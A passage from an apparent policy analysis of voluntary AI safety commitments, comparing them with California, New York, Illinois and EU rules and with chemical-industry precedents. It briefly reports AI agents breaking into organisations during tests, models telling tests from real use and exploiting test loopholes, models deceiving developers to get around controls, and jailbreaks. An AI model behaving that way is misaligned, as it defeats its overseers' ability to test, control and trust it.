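| Effect on promises | Ended a duty to pause | Added auditors and board committees |
| Main critics | Specialists, watchdogs and disappointed supporters | Members of Congress and academics |
| Known break-ins by AI agents during tests | None on this scale | At Hugging Face and three other organisations |
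| Insider warnings | Earlier ones, with a narrower response | Three resignations that month |
| Time until the midterm elections | Eight months | Five weeks |

Almost every factor that might attract attention was stronger in September. Comparing the two events can't show which factor mattered, because there are only two and they differ in so many ways. The president's involvement alone might have put the accord on the evening news.

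Politicians' interest jumped in the two days after Coxon's posts. The election was still eight weeks away and the break-in at Hugging Face was nearly two months old, so neither can explain the timing, and the posts were very probably the trigger. But the election and the break-in may explain why so many politicians were ready to respond.

The causes may also have strengthened each other. Suppose a resignation alone would lead to 10 news stories and a break-in alone to 20, but both together would lead to 100 because the break-in makes the researcher's warning believable. The extra 70 stories would come from the combination. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, mentioned both causes in one sentence that week: "Safety researchers are resigning, powerful AI models are breaking out of their labs".

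More cases would help researchers estimate how much attention a ceremony attracts without a break-in or an election. For example, they could compare coverage of the accord with coverage of the White House ceremony of July 2023, which also had a president and famous companies, but no break-in and no election that year. They could also count the articles and speeches that mention a specific commitment each week, instead of those that mention AI in general.

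Under the accord, the six companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, in a holiday week eight weeks after the election. If one misses the deadline and no new accident has happened, the reaction will also show how much journalists and legislators care about a commitment when nothing else draws their attention to it.

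## Do voluntary commitments work as policy?

Even if all six companies keep their promise to hire an auditor by 31 December, the promise may not make anyone safer. A company might have planned to hire one anyway, or might not show its auditor anything important. To judge commitments as policy, an analyst has to compare what companies do with what they would have done if they had promised nothing.

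Nobody appears to have rigorously compared what AI developers did under voluntary commitments with what they would have done without them. Researchers have made this comparison for voluntary programmes in other industries, mostly on pollution, and often found that companies met their targets by doing little more than they would have done anyway. AI developers can make commitments much faster than legislators can pass laws, but competition gives developers strong reasons to abandon the expensive ones.

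### Six tests

The table applies six tests to an invented promise. The developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model that broke into mock company networks, promises to test every new model for hacking ability before release.

| Test | Question | Kestrel's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which developers and models does the promise apply to? | A rival that never promised can release an untested model |
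| Additionality | What does the company do that it would not have done otherwise? | It may have been running these tests for years |
| Verifiability | Can outsiders find out whether it kept the promise? | They see a summary in the system card, but not the tests |
| Compliance | Did it keep the promise? | It tested nine of its last ten models |
| Durability | Does it still keep the promise when that becomes expensive? | A rival is about to release a model, and testing would take a month |
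| Effect on later law | Does the promise make a good law more likely? | Legislators might copy it into a bill, or decide that they need no bill |

A voluntary commitment can score well on compliance and coverage because it is vague. Vague promises are easy to keep and attract more signatories, but they may change very little. A demanding promise might attract only three companies and still be worth more if those three build the most dangerous models.

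The scores that outside assessors publish say little about additionality, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to rely on promises.

### Keeping a promise without changing anything

Suppose company A makes ten promises, eight of which describe things it already does. It keeps those eight and one of the two new ones, so its compliance score is 90%, but it has changed only one thing. If it had left out the two new promises, it would have scored 100% and changed nothing. Company B makes four promises, all new, and keeps two, so it scores 50% but has changed two things. A newspaper ranking the companies by score would put A far ahead, although B's promises led to twice as many changes.

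Companies have good reason to promise what they already do, since they know their own practices and help choose the wording. For example, they would have reported what their models can do even without the White House commitment, because that information helps sell the models.

A promise to continue an existing practice can still have an effect once the practice becomes inconvenient. A company that has publicly promised to run a test may find it harder to drop the test quietly two years later, when a product is late.

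The Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework is the voluntary commitment most likely to have changed companies' behaviour. The number of published frameworks more than doubled in 2025, the year of the deadline. But in the same year the European Union published a code of practice on managing the risks of advanced models, and California passed a law on safety frameworks, so some companies might have written a framework without the Seoul commitments. Writing a safety framework is also a much smaller change than building a model differently.

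### The International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments requested and more than 100 experts helped to produce, concluded that the effectiveness of frontier safety frameworks was uncertain. It described the frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations currently use, but found that they varied greatly in scope, thresholds and enforceability.

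They gave several reasons for the uncertainty. Most frameworks were recent, companies published little about how they applied them, and there were no standardised external audits. Unlike risk managers in aviation or nuclear power, developers typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. The frameworks also focused on a few dangers and gave less attention to others, such as unlawful surveillance and fake intimate images.

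Bengio and colleagues judged the effectiveness of voluntary commitments uncertain, which doesn't mean the commitments are ineffective. Their verdict also doesn't show that laws work better, because they thought it too early to judge in detail how new legal requirements in the European Union, South Korea and California would affect companies' practices.

One of their findings is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. Even a developer that ran all the tests it had promised and published the results honestly could be wrong about its model. Compliance scores would not reveal this, because the fault would lie in the tests.

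### Speed and flexibility

Several people told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. The record supports them on speed. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments within months of GPT-4's release, but Congress had not passed a law on frontier safety by early December 2026.

The case for flexibility is that rules written for one generation of models may not suit the next, while a company can rewrite its own framework in a week. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a July 2026 essay on AI policy, predicted that if the administration published a safety standard the next day, it might be irrelevant by September.

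A company can weaken a voluntary commitment in a week, as critics accused several companies of doing. A law can also be flexible if it lets a regulator update the list of tests, but the regulator would have to be competent and quick, which is hard to achieve.

Others defend self-regulation mainly because they are pessimistic about politics. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, argued that self-regulation offered the best prospect for sensible measures on AI, noting that most Americans in both parties didn't know which party had the better plan. On this view, a weak promise should be compared with the law Congress would actually pass rather than an ideal one, and for three years Congress passed none.

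This is a serious argument, but it assumes the promises have no effect on what Congress does. If they reduce demand for a law, as voluntary action did in some of the environmental experiments, they may be part of why Congress hasn't passed one.

### Learning before legislating

Voluntary commitments can also serve as prototypes for laws. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Voluntary commitments let companies try out a rule, so legislators can see what goes wrong before they impose it on everyone.

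Anthropic's trouble with its ambiguous thresholds is a good example. A legislature that copied them into law in 2023 would have been enforcing a standard that Anthropic itself could not apply with confidence.

However, legislators can learn from an experiment only if they see the results. According to Bengio and colleagues, policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their models and how well the safeguards work. Anthropic chose to describe its difficulties, but another company could have learned the same lessons and kept them private. Voluntary commitments would be more useful to Congress if they always included a duty to report failures, and if someone set a date for deciding what to do with the lessons.

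### Setting a standard for slower companies

A joint commitment can also help companies that have given safety little thought, because it lists what the leaders do. Outsiders can then ask the slower companies why they don't do the same.

A voluntary commitment can also cross borders more easily than a law. No single legislature could have set domestic rules for all the Seoul signatories. According to Transformer, Amazon vice-president Shannon Kellogg said the White House commitments had been a foundation for work with governments globally.

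But slower companies can sign without catching up, and several Seoul signatories published no framework. A list is useful to companies that want to improve, but those that mainly want to be named alongside Google may have no reason to do more than sign.

### Wheeler's objections

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has made the most developed case against relying on voluntary commitments. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings, 2024), which he wrote with Blair Levin, identifies two root problems with a voluntary safety code. A single careless company can cause the harm that the others are trying to prevent, and the code by definition has no enforcement. Without enforceable standards that apply to everyone, Wheeler and Levin expected a "race to the bottom" in which some companies cut corners for profit and everyone else suffers the consequences.

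Wheeler and Levin wanted industry to keep a large role. They proposed that companies and civil society write the standards together under supervision, that the market reward companies for exceeding them, and that someone check compliance and impose penalties. One of their models was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under a code that a federal agency oversees.

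Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a plan for common standards that AI executives presented to world leaders in June. It argues that if compliance is voluntary, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Brookings' *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* objects that the September accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

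The weakest-link objection to voluntary commitments also applies to national laws. An American law would not bind a developer in China that releases a model for anyone to download. But it would bind every developer in the United States, including any that refused to sign a voluntary commitment, so it would still leave fewer gaps.

One reply to concerns about enforcement is that companies can suffer for breaking a promise even if no law mentions it. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, points out in *Slippery slop* that AI companies are already subject to laws on defective products, negligence and deceptive business practices, but she uses this to argue against self-regulation. She writes that Meta's efforts to govern itself from about 2018 seemed intended to forestall government scrutiny, and that jury trials later revealed it had concealed evidence that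 its products harmed children.

Meta also provides a more favourable example. It set up an Oversight Board with the legal authority to overrule it on what users may post. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, by someone who helped design the board, credits it with real power but says it lacks participation from other companies. So a company can bind itself to an outside body's decisions, but none of the AI commitments goes that far. The September accord requires an outside assessment but doesn't oblige a company to hold back a model that the assessor considers unsafe.

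Companies also choose how to interpret their commitments. The White House text mentioned testing whether models could copy themselves, but Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to be running such tests a year later. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training.

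Even some people who make voluntary commitments agree that the commitments are not enough. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 30 November that set out five principles for AI legislation and warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

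### Why competitors drop expensive safeguards

A simple game shows how competition can lead two developers to break a promise that both would like to keep. Each has promised to use a costly safeguard, such as a month of extra testing. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the safeguard | Developer 3, rival 3 | Developer 1, rival 4 |
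| Developer drops it | Developer 4, rival 1 | Developer 2, rival 2 |

If its rival keeps a safeguard, a developer can raise its own payoff from 3 to 4 by dropping it. If the rival drops the safeguard, the developer can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by doing the same. Each developer therefore gains by dropping the safeguard whatever the other does, so both drop it and get 2 each, although both keeping it would have given them 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither developer is reckless and both wish the whole industry were more careful.

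Now suppose outsiders detect a breach with probability *p*, and a detected breach lowers the developer's payoff by *F* through fines, lost customers or resignations. Breaking the promise then lowers its expected payoff by *pF*. If the rival keeps its promise, the developer gets 3 for keeping its own and 4 − *pF* for breaking it, so keeping it is better only when *pF* is greater than 1. If the rival breaks its promise, the developer gets 1 for keeping its own and 2 − *pF* for breaking it, so the condition is the same.

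Scrutiny works mainly by raising *p*, the probability that outsiders detect a breach. If the penalty for a detected breach is 4 and outsiders notice one breach in ten, the expected penalty is 0.4, which is too low to keep the developer from dropping the safeguard. If they catch half of all breaches, the expected penalty rises to 2, and the developer keeps the safeguard.

But if the developer loses only 0.5 when a breach is detected, it still gains overall from breaching at *p* = 1, so no increase in *p* can change its decision. xAI's apparent breach of its limit on lying, which did the company little harm, resembled this case. Critics can raise *F* as well as *p* if customers or employees respond to them, but only people with some power over the company can make *F* large.

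Vague promises weaken the deterrent further, because a company that keeps one may still be accused of breaking it. Let *q* be the probability that critics wrongly accuse a compliant company and it suffers the same penalty, *F*. The developer then expects to lose *qF* even if it keeps the promise, so keeping it is better only when (*p* − *q*)*F* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 4, a 50% chance of detection and a 30% chance of a false accusation, (*p* − *q*)*F* is 0.8, so the developer is better off breaking the promise. Clear wording and a credible audit would lower *q*, so careful companies have a reason to want them too.

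The temptation to cheat also varies over time. Hyperdimensional notes that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. If the gain from dropping a safeguard rises from 1 point to 3 just before a release, an expected penalty of 2 points is no longer enough to deter the developer.

A developer in that position can revise its promise instead of breaking it, as Anthropic did with its duty to pause, and critics will find it harder to call that a breach. Voluntary government testing has the same weakness. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes that developers can leave the federal testing centre at any time, which limits *F*. It also argues that the centre's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models reliably, which limits *p*.

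Developers that deal with each other repeatedly have another reason to cooperate. Suppose each keeps the safeguard until it sees the other drop it, then drops it for good. A developer that cheats gains one point now but loses one in every later round, because both then get 2 instead of 3. If the probability of another round after each one is *d*, the expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 1 when *d* is at least one half. The promise can then last without any outside penalty, but only if each developer can see what the other is doing. It is also less likely to last if the developers think the next model could settle the race, since they would expect few later rounds.

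In the game, every safeguard is a pure cost to the company, but some real safeguards also benefit it. Protecting a model's weights from theft protects the company's most valuable property. A developer whose model causes a disaster could lose far more than a month's sales. If a safeguard reduces a company's expected losses by more than the company would gain by dropping it, the company should keep it even without a promise. Voluntary commitments therefore probably work best when the company's interests overlap with the public's. They are least reliable for measures such as a long pause, where the company would bear most of the cost and everyone would share the benefit.

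### Responsible Care

The closest precedent is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe it as a response to the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India. The researcher Jennifer Nash found that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe, and AI fits that description well.

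In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used the programme to test two predictions. Supporters of self-regulation argued that joining would make environmental improvement a normal part of how companies worked, while critics expected companies to exploit the lack of explicit penalties. The findings favoured the critics. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism could overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful self-regulatory institution, and that effective self-regulation was difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

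In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that some members might be polluting more than similar companies outside the programme, and that many did almost nothing to improve, which cancelled out the efforts of companies such as DuPont.

Economists later compared members' plants with similar plants owned by other companies and found no relative improvement. In several of their calculations, air pollution from members' plants, adjusted for toxicity and the scale of production, rose by 7% to 9% relative to the other plants. This was a setback of more than a year's normal progress, since the same measure was falling by an average of 6% a year across all plants.

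*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three mechanisms that can cause this kind of failure. With adverse selection, the companies with the worst records join because they have the most to gain from a good name. With moral hazard, members make less effort once they have joined because outsiders can't see what they do. Free riding occurs when companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. All three could occur among AI developers, although adverse selection seems less of a problem so far, since the companies with the strongest safety records have usually been among the first to sign.

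Responsible Care may have done better as a model for legislation than as a voluntary programme. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) notes that it had much in common with rules that Congress added to the Clean Air Act. Those rules required companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident might happen and write a plan to prevent one. The industry and Congress developed their requirements at about the same time, so the resemblance doesn't prove that one copied the other. But it shows that a disappointing voluntary programme need not stop a similar law from passing.

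### A government pollution programme

The 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency launched in 1991, was more like the White House commitments because a government asked companies to join. The agency aimed to reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies set their own targets and faced no penalty for missing them. The agency announced that the country had reached the final goal a year early.

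Part of the success came from how the agency counted reductions. The baseline was three years before the programme began, so the total included reductions the programme could not have caused. If releases had fallen from 100 in 1988 to 75 in 1991, and then to 50, half of the reduction would have come before anyone joined. Companies also had to phase out two of the 17 chemicals under other rules because they damaged the ozone layer.

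The economists Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam tried to isolate the programme's effect in a 2008 study of participating companies. They concluded that participation reduced pollution and that regulators rewarded participants with fewer inspections. Other economists have disagreed about whether the programme caused the reductions. If Innes and Sam were right, the programme worked partly because of this reward. Vidovic and Khanna describe a similar incentive in Mexico, where a company with a "clean" certificate could delay inspections and possible fines. American AI developers faced no routine federal safety inspections in 2023, so the White House had no comparable reward to offer.

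In 2003 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reviewed voluntary environmental programmes in its members. It found that most had met their targets, but only a few had improved the environment significantly more than would have happened anyway. This matches company A's record of high compliance with little additional effect. The OECD also thought that many programmes would perform better if governments credibly threatened to use other measures when companies missed their targets.

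### The nuclear exception

Supporters of self-regulation can point to a better result in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies feared that one more bad operator would destroy public confidence in all of them. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) credits the institute with making the industry safer and more profitable. The article's writer sits on the institute's advisory board, but Free Systems also reports that the industry's safety record improved markedly after the institute began work.

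But nuclear companies also had a federal regulator throughout that could shut down a plant. The inspectors from other companies added expertise to that system and did not replace it. The Los Angeles Times article argues that industries regulate themselves partly because they know the government might otherwise impose something more onerous. It suggests that AI's biggest problem may be that the American government can no longer make that threat credibly. The November elections made the threat more credible than when the article appeared in September, though President Trump can still veto a law.

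Peer inspection would also be harder to arrange in AI. A nuclear operator loses little by showing its plant to a company that sells electricity in another state. AI developers, however, compete for the same customers and guard their methods. The Los Angeles Times writer suggests hiring well-paid engineers from outside the companies instead of borrowing staff from competitors.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

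Researchers could evaluate the chemical industry's voluntary programmes because American law required plants to report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined. AI has no equivalent public record of dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. There are also only about a dozen leading AI developers, compared with thousands of chemical plants, and most have signed some commitment, which leaves hardly any non-signatories for comparison.

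The harms also differ. A chemical company that achieves half of a promised reduction in pollution has usually delivered about half of the benefit, but a developer that applies half of its safeguards against biological weapons may have delivered almost none if a determined user can exploit the gaps. Some commitments concern events that may never happen, such as a model crossing a critical threshold, so a company can have a perfect record simply because its commitment has never been tested.

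Because so few companies build the most capable AI models, a government could check all of them with a much smaller staff than it would need to inspect thousands of chemical plants. Google has proposed a similar arrangement. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, suggests that an independent organisation, with industry backing and federal oversight, set safety standards and verify audits of the most advanced models. This would make broken promises easier to detect, but the audits would still be voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail one could decline.

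## What changes when a voluntary commitment gains legal force?

A law can limit a developer's freedom to decline an audit or rewrite a promise that is expensive to keep. California already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, New York will do so from January 2027, and Illinois will require them to hire auditors to check their compliance. Much older consumer protection laws may also apply to a company that misleads the public about its safety work.

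The state laws mostly hold a company to its own written commitments. None sets a level of danger above which a developer must withhold a model, so a developer's legal duty is only as specific as its promise.

### Holding a company to its own framework

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

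*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the Act, requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The words "comply with" matter most because they make it unlawful for a company to ignore its own framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, outside assessors, and the risks of models it uses only internally.

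SB 53 also requires the company to publish a report by the day it releases a new model, summarising its risk tests, their results and the part outsiders played. The report can be a system card. In 2025, Google delayed the report on an experimental model. That would be harder under SB 53, because the law counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless the main purpose of giving them access is to develop or evaluate the model.

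The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers of frontier models have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. It covers stolen weights or loss of control, if either leads to death or injury, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it clearly increases the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI might not have had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody is known to have been hurt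 and the Act's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A researcher who works on the early stages of training, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of California's wording. But it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the ten subjects, and it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office, funded by large developers, that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. New York can therefore ask for more information as models change, without passing another law.

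Outsiders cannot easily tell which models these laws cover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found only three models above 10^26 calculations in one research group's estimates as of May 2026. The true number is probably higher, because developers often keep their computing figures secret. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition.

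### The temptation to write vaguely

A company that writes its own legal duties has a reason to make them easy to keep. Suppose one company promises not to release a model if outside testers get past its safeguards more than five times in 100 attempts, while another promises to "consider" outside testing where appropriate. Testers get past the first company's safeguards eight times in 100 attempts, and the second company decides not to hire any testers. If both release their models, only the first has clearly broken its commitment, even though it knows far more about its model's weaknesses.

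Stelling and colleagues found a lot of discretionary wording in the frameworks they scored, and they say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. A court hearing the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would first have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant.

Larger fines alone would not solve this. If a month's delay costs a developer $50 million, a $1 million fine won't persuade it to wait. A $100 million fine might, but only if the developer's framework required it to wait, and the developer would then have a much stronger reason to remove that requirement. For large fines to be useful, a legislature would also have to specify what a framework must contain. California lists the subjects but lets developers decide what to say about most of them, so a developer might satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses any.

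Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. Both states allow this if a large developer publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Kestrel's developer might try to drop its month of extra testing on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and publish the change and its reasons three weeks later. A court might reject that, but neither law explicitly requires a weaker rule to be published before it takes effect.

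A company can also publish one framework to satisfy the law and keep more ambitious promises in a separate policy. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It's uncertain whether the attorney general could also enforce the separate policy, though the ban on misleading statements would still apply to what a company said about it.

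Some of these incentives favour clear commitments, because outside assessors prefer them and customers and recruits may too. But before these laws, a company that broke a clear promise mainly risked its reputation, and now it also risks a lawsuit.

### Auditors in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Cooley, another law firm, suggests in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that regulation may be moving from disclosure towards outside verification.

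The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate first passed has detailed rules for these audits. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The company must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything it has published, though it may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on company premises.

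The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

These rules settle questions the September accord left open, such as what an auditor may see and whether the public will learn the result. The accord's signatories are due to hire their auditors a year before the Illinois duty begins, and could adopt the same rules voluntarily.

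But the company still chooses its auditor and can replace it the following year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The audit also checks whether the company obeyed the law and followed its framework, not whether the framework was any good. If Kestrel's developer promised to test every model and tested nine out of ten, the auditor should find the missing test. If it promised to test models "where appropriate", the auditor would have to decide whether skipping one was appropriate, perhaps relying mostly on the company's own reasons.

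| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

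Members of the public can't sue for these penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California doesn't expressly rule them out, and it lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

Regulating auditors could reduce the pressure on them to please their clients, because an auditor that goes easy on a client would risk losing its official approval. As written in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of misconduct, and SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut have enacted an approach based on independent verification organisations.

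### When a broken promise is deception

Even without a law on AI, a regulator may be able to treat a false safety promise as deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it has brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The commission's usual test has three elements:

1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
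2. It was likely to mislead customers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or did.

The commission doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

The September accord looks weak, but it would be easier to enforce if the FTC could act against signatories that broke their commitments. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though it left other questions unanswered.

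That argument works best when a company makes a false statement of fact. Suppose a signatory tells customers that an independent auditor is checking its controls when it hasn't hired one. A small firm deciding which model to buy might reasonably rely on that statement.

A missed deadline would be harder to punish. A company that sincerely planned to hire an auditor by 31 December and failed may not have misled anyone when it made the promise. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had never intended to comply, or had let customers keep believing it had complied. If the company openly announced that it was dropping the promise, customers who bought its products afterwards could hardly claim that the promise had deceived them.

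Materiality is another obstacle. The six companies made their promises at a White House ceremony, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker has a board committee. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, but a company could try to show that its promise did not affect customers' choices. It could also dispute the meaning of "independent".

For a first offence, the FTC can usually obtain an order but not a civil fine. Breaking that order can lead to large penalties. The commission would also have to choose to bring the case, and its chairman helps lead President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws and don't answer to the president.

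SB 53's ban on misleading statements avoids part of the problem, because California doesn't have to show that a statement would have influenced a purchase. But the ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI might use that defence for its statements about GPT-5.3-Codex, since it claims to have followed its framework as it understood it. Deception law could therefore apply to a signatory that lied about the accord, but it would do little about one that interpreted the accord loosely or publicly withdrew.

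### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattacks. CSIS notes that these duties are broadly worded, so a voluntary code of practice details how to meet them.

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. In return, as Stelling and colleagues explain, it must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

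The code leaves a company less room to set its own easy standard. It requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts. Companies complained that the requirement went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who led the group drafting the measures on reducing risk, insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". Both exceptions could become loopholes, since the company will probably be the first to judge whether they apply.

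European rules also cover more models and more kinds of harm. The strictest duties start at 10^25 training calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. The code includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the state laws leave out.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, though models already on the European market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, by contrast, doesn't let the state's attorney general take a model off the market.

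### A prototype for the law, or a ceiling on it?

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal Anthropic wrote for legislators. It found that modest bills similar to existing industry practice had become law, while the most demanding ones had failed.

California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and placed duties on operators of computing clusters. Its successor, SB 53, was much milder. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals had included a "kill switch" and outside audits. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of internal models out of public view.

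New York's bill shrank in a similar way. It originally banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but this ban was later removed. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reported that the state had scaled back developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry.

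Voluntary frameworks can be read as prototypes for the laws. Both legislatures stated in their acts that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting enough. The legislatures could then require slower companies to do what others had shown to be workable. Newsom later offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

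The less favourable reading is that the frameworks limited how much the law would demand. Once companies had defined responsible behaviour as publishing a framework, stricter requirements could look extreme. CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", because the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. This would fit the environmental experiments in which voluntary action lowered support for much stricter laws.

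The laws go beyond the Seoul commitments by adding fines and duties to report incidents, and California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. But they require less than the companies promised in Seoul about withholding dangerous models. A company that writes a halting condition into its framework may have to obey it, but no state requires it to include one.

CSIS illustrates the gap between voluntary and legally binding commitments with Mythos, an Anthropic model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations, and CSIS argues that no authority could have compelled that decision. In June, though, the federal government used export controls, which have a different purpose, to block access for people who weren't US citizens.

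The frameworks may also get too much blame for the weakness of the laws. Lobbying, Newsom's veto and the Trump administration's hostility to state regulation could have weakened the bills anyway, and without the frameworks there might have been no law. Illinois is the best evidence that the frameworks don't set a fixed limit on what laws can require, because it kept the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. A pending bill in Michigan would also require audits, though CSIS thinks legislators may remove that requirement.

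### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws that already required developers to follow their frameworks. The best-known allegation under it still concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, and no penalty has been announced. The federal government may also obstruct state enforcement. CSIS reports that an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

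Much of the evidence will stay confidential. AGORA's text of SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of internal models from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymized information about the incidents it has reviewed, so readers may learn that a developer lost control of a model but not which developer.
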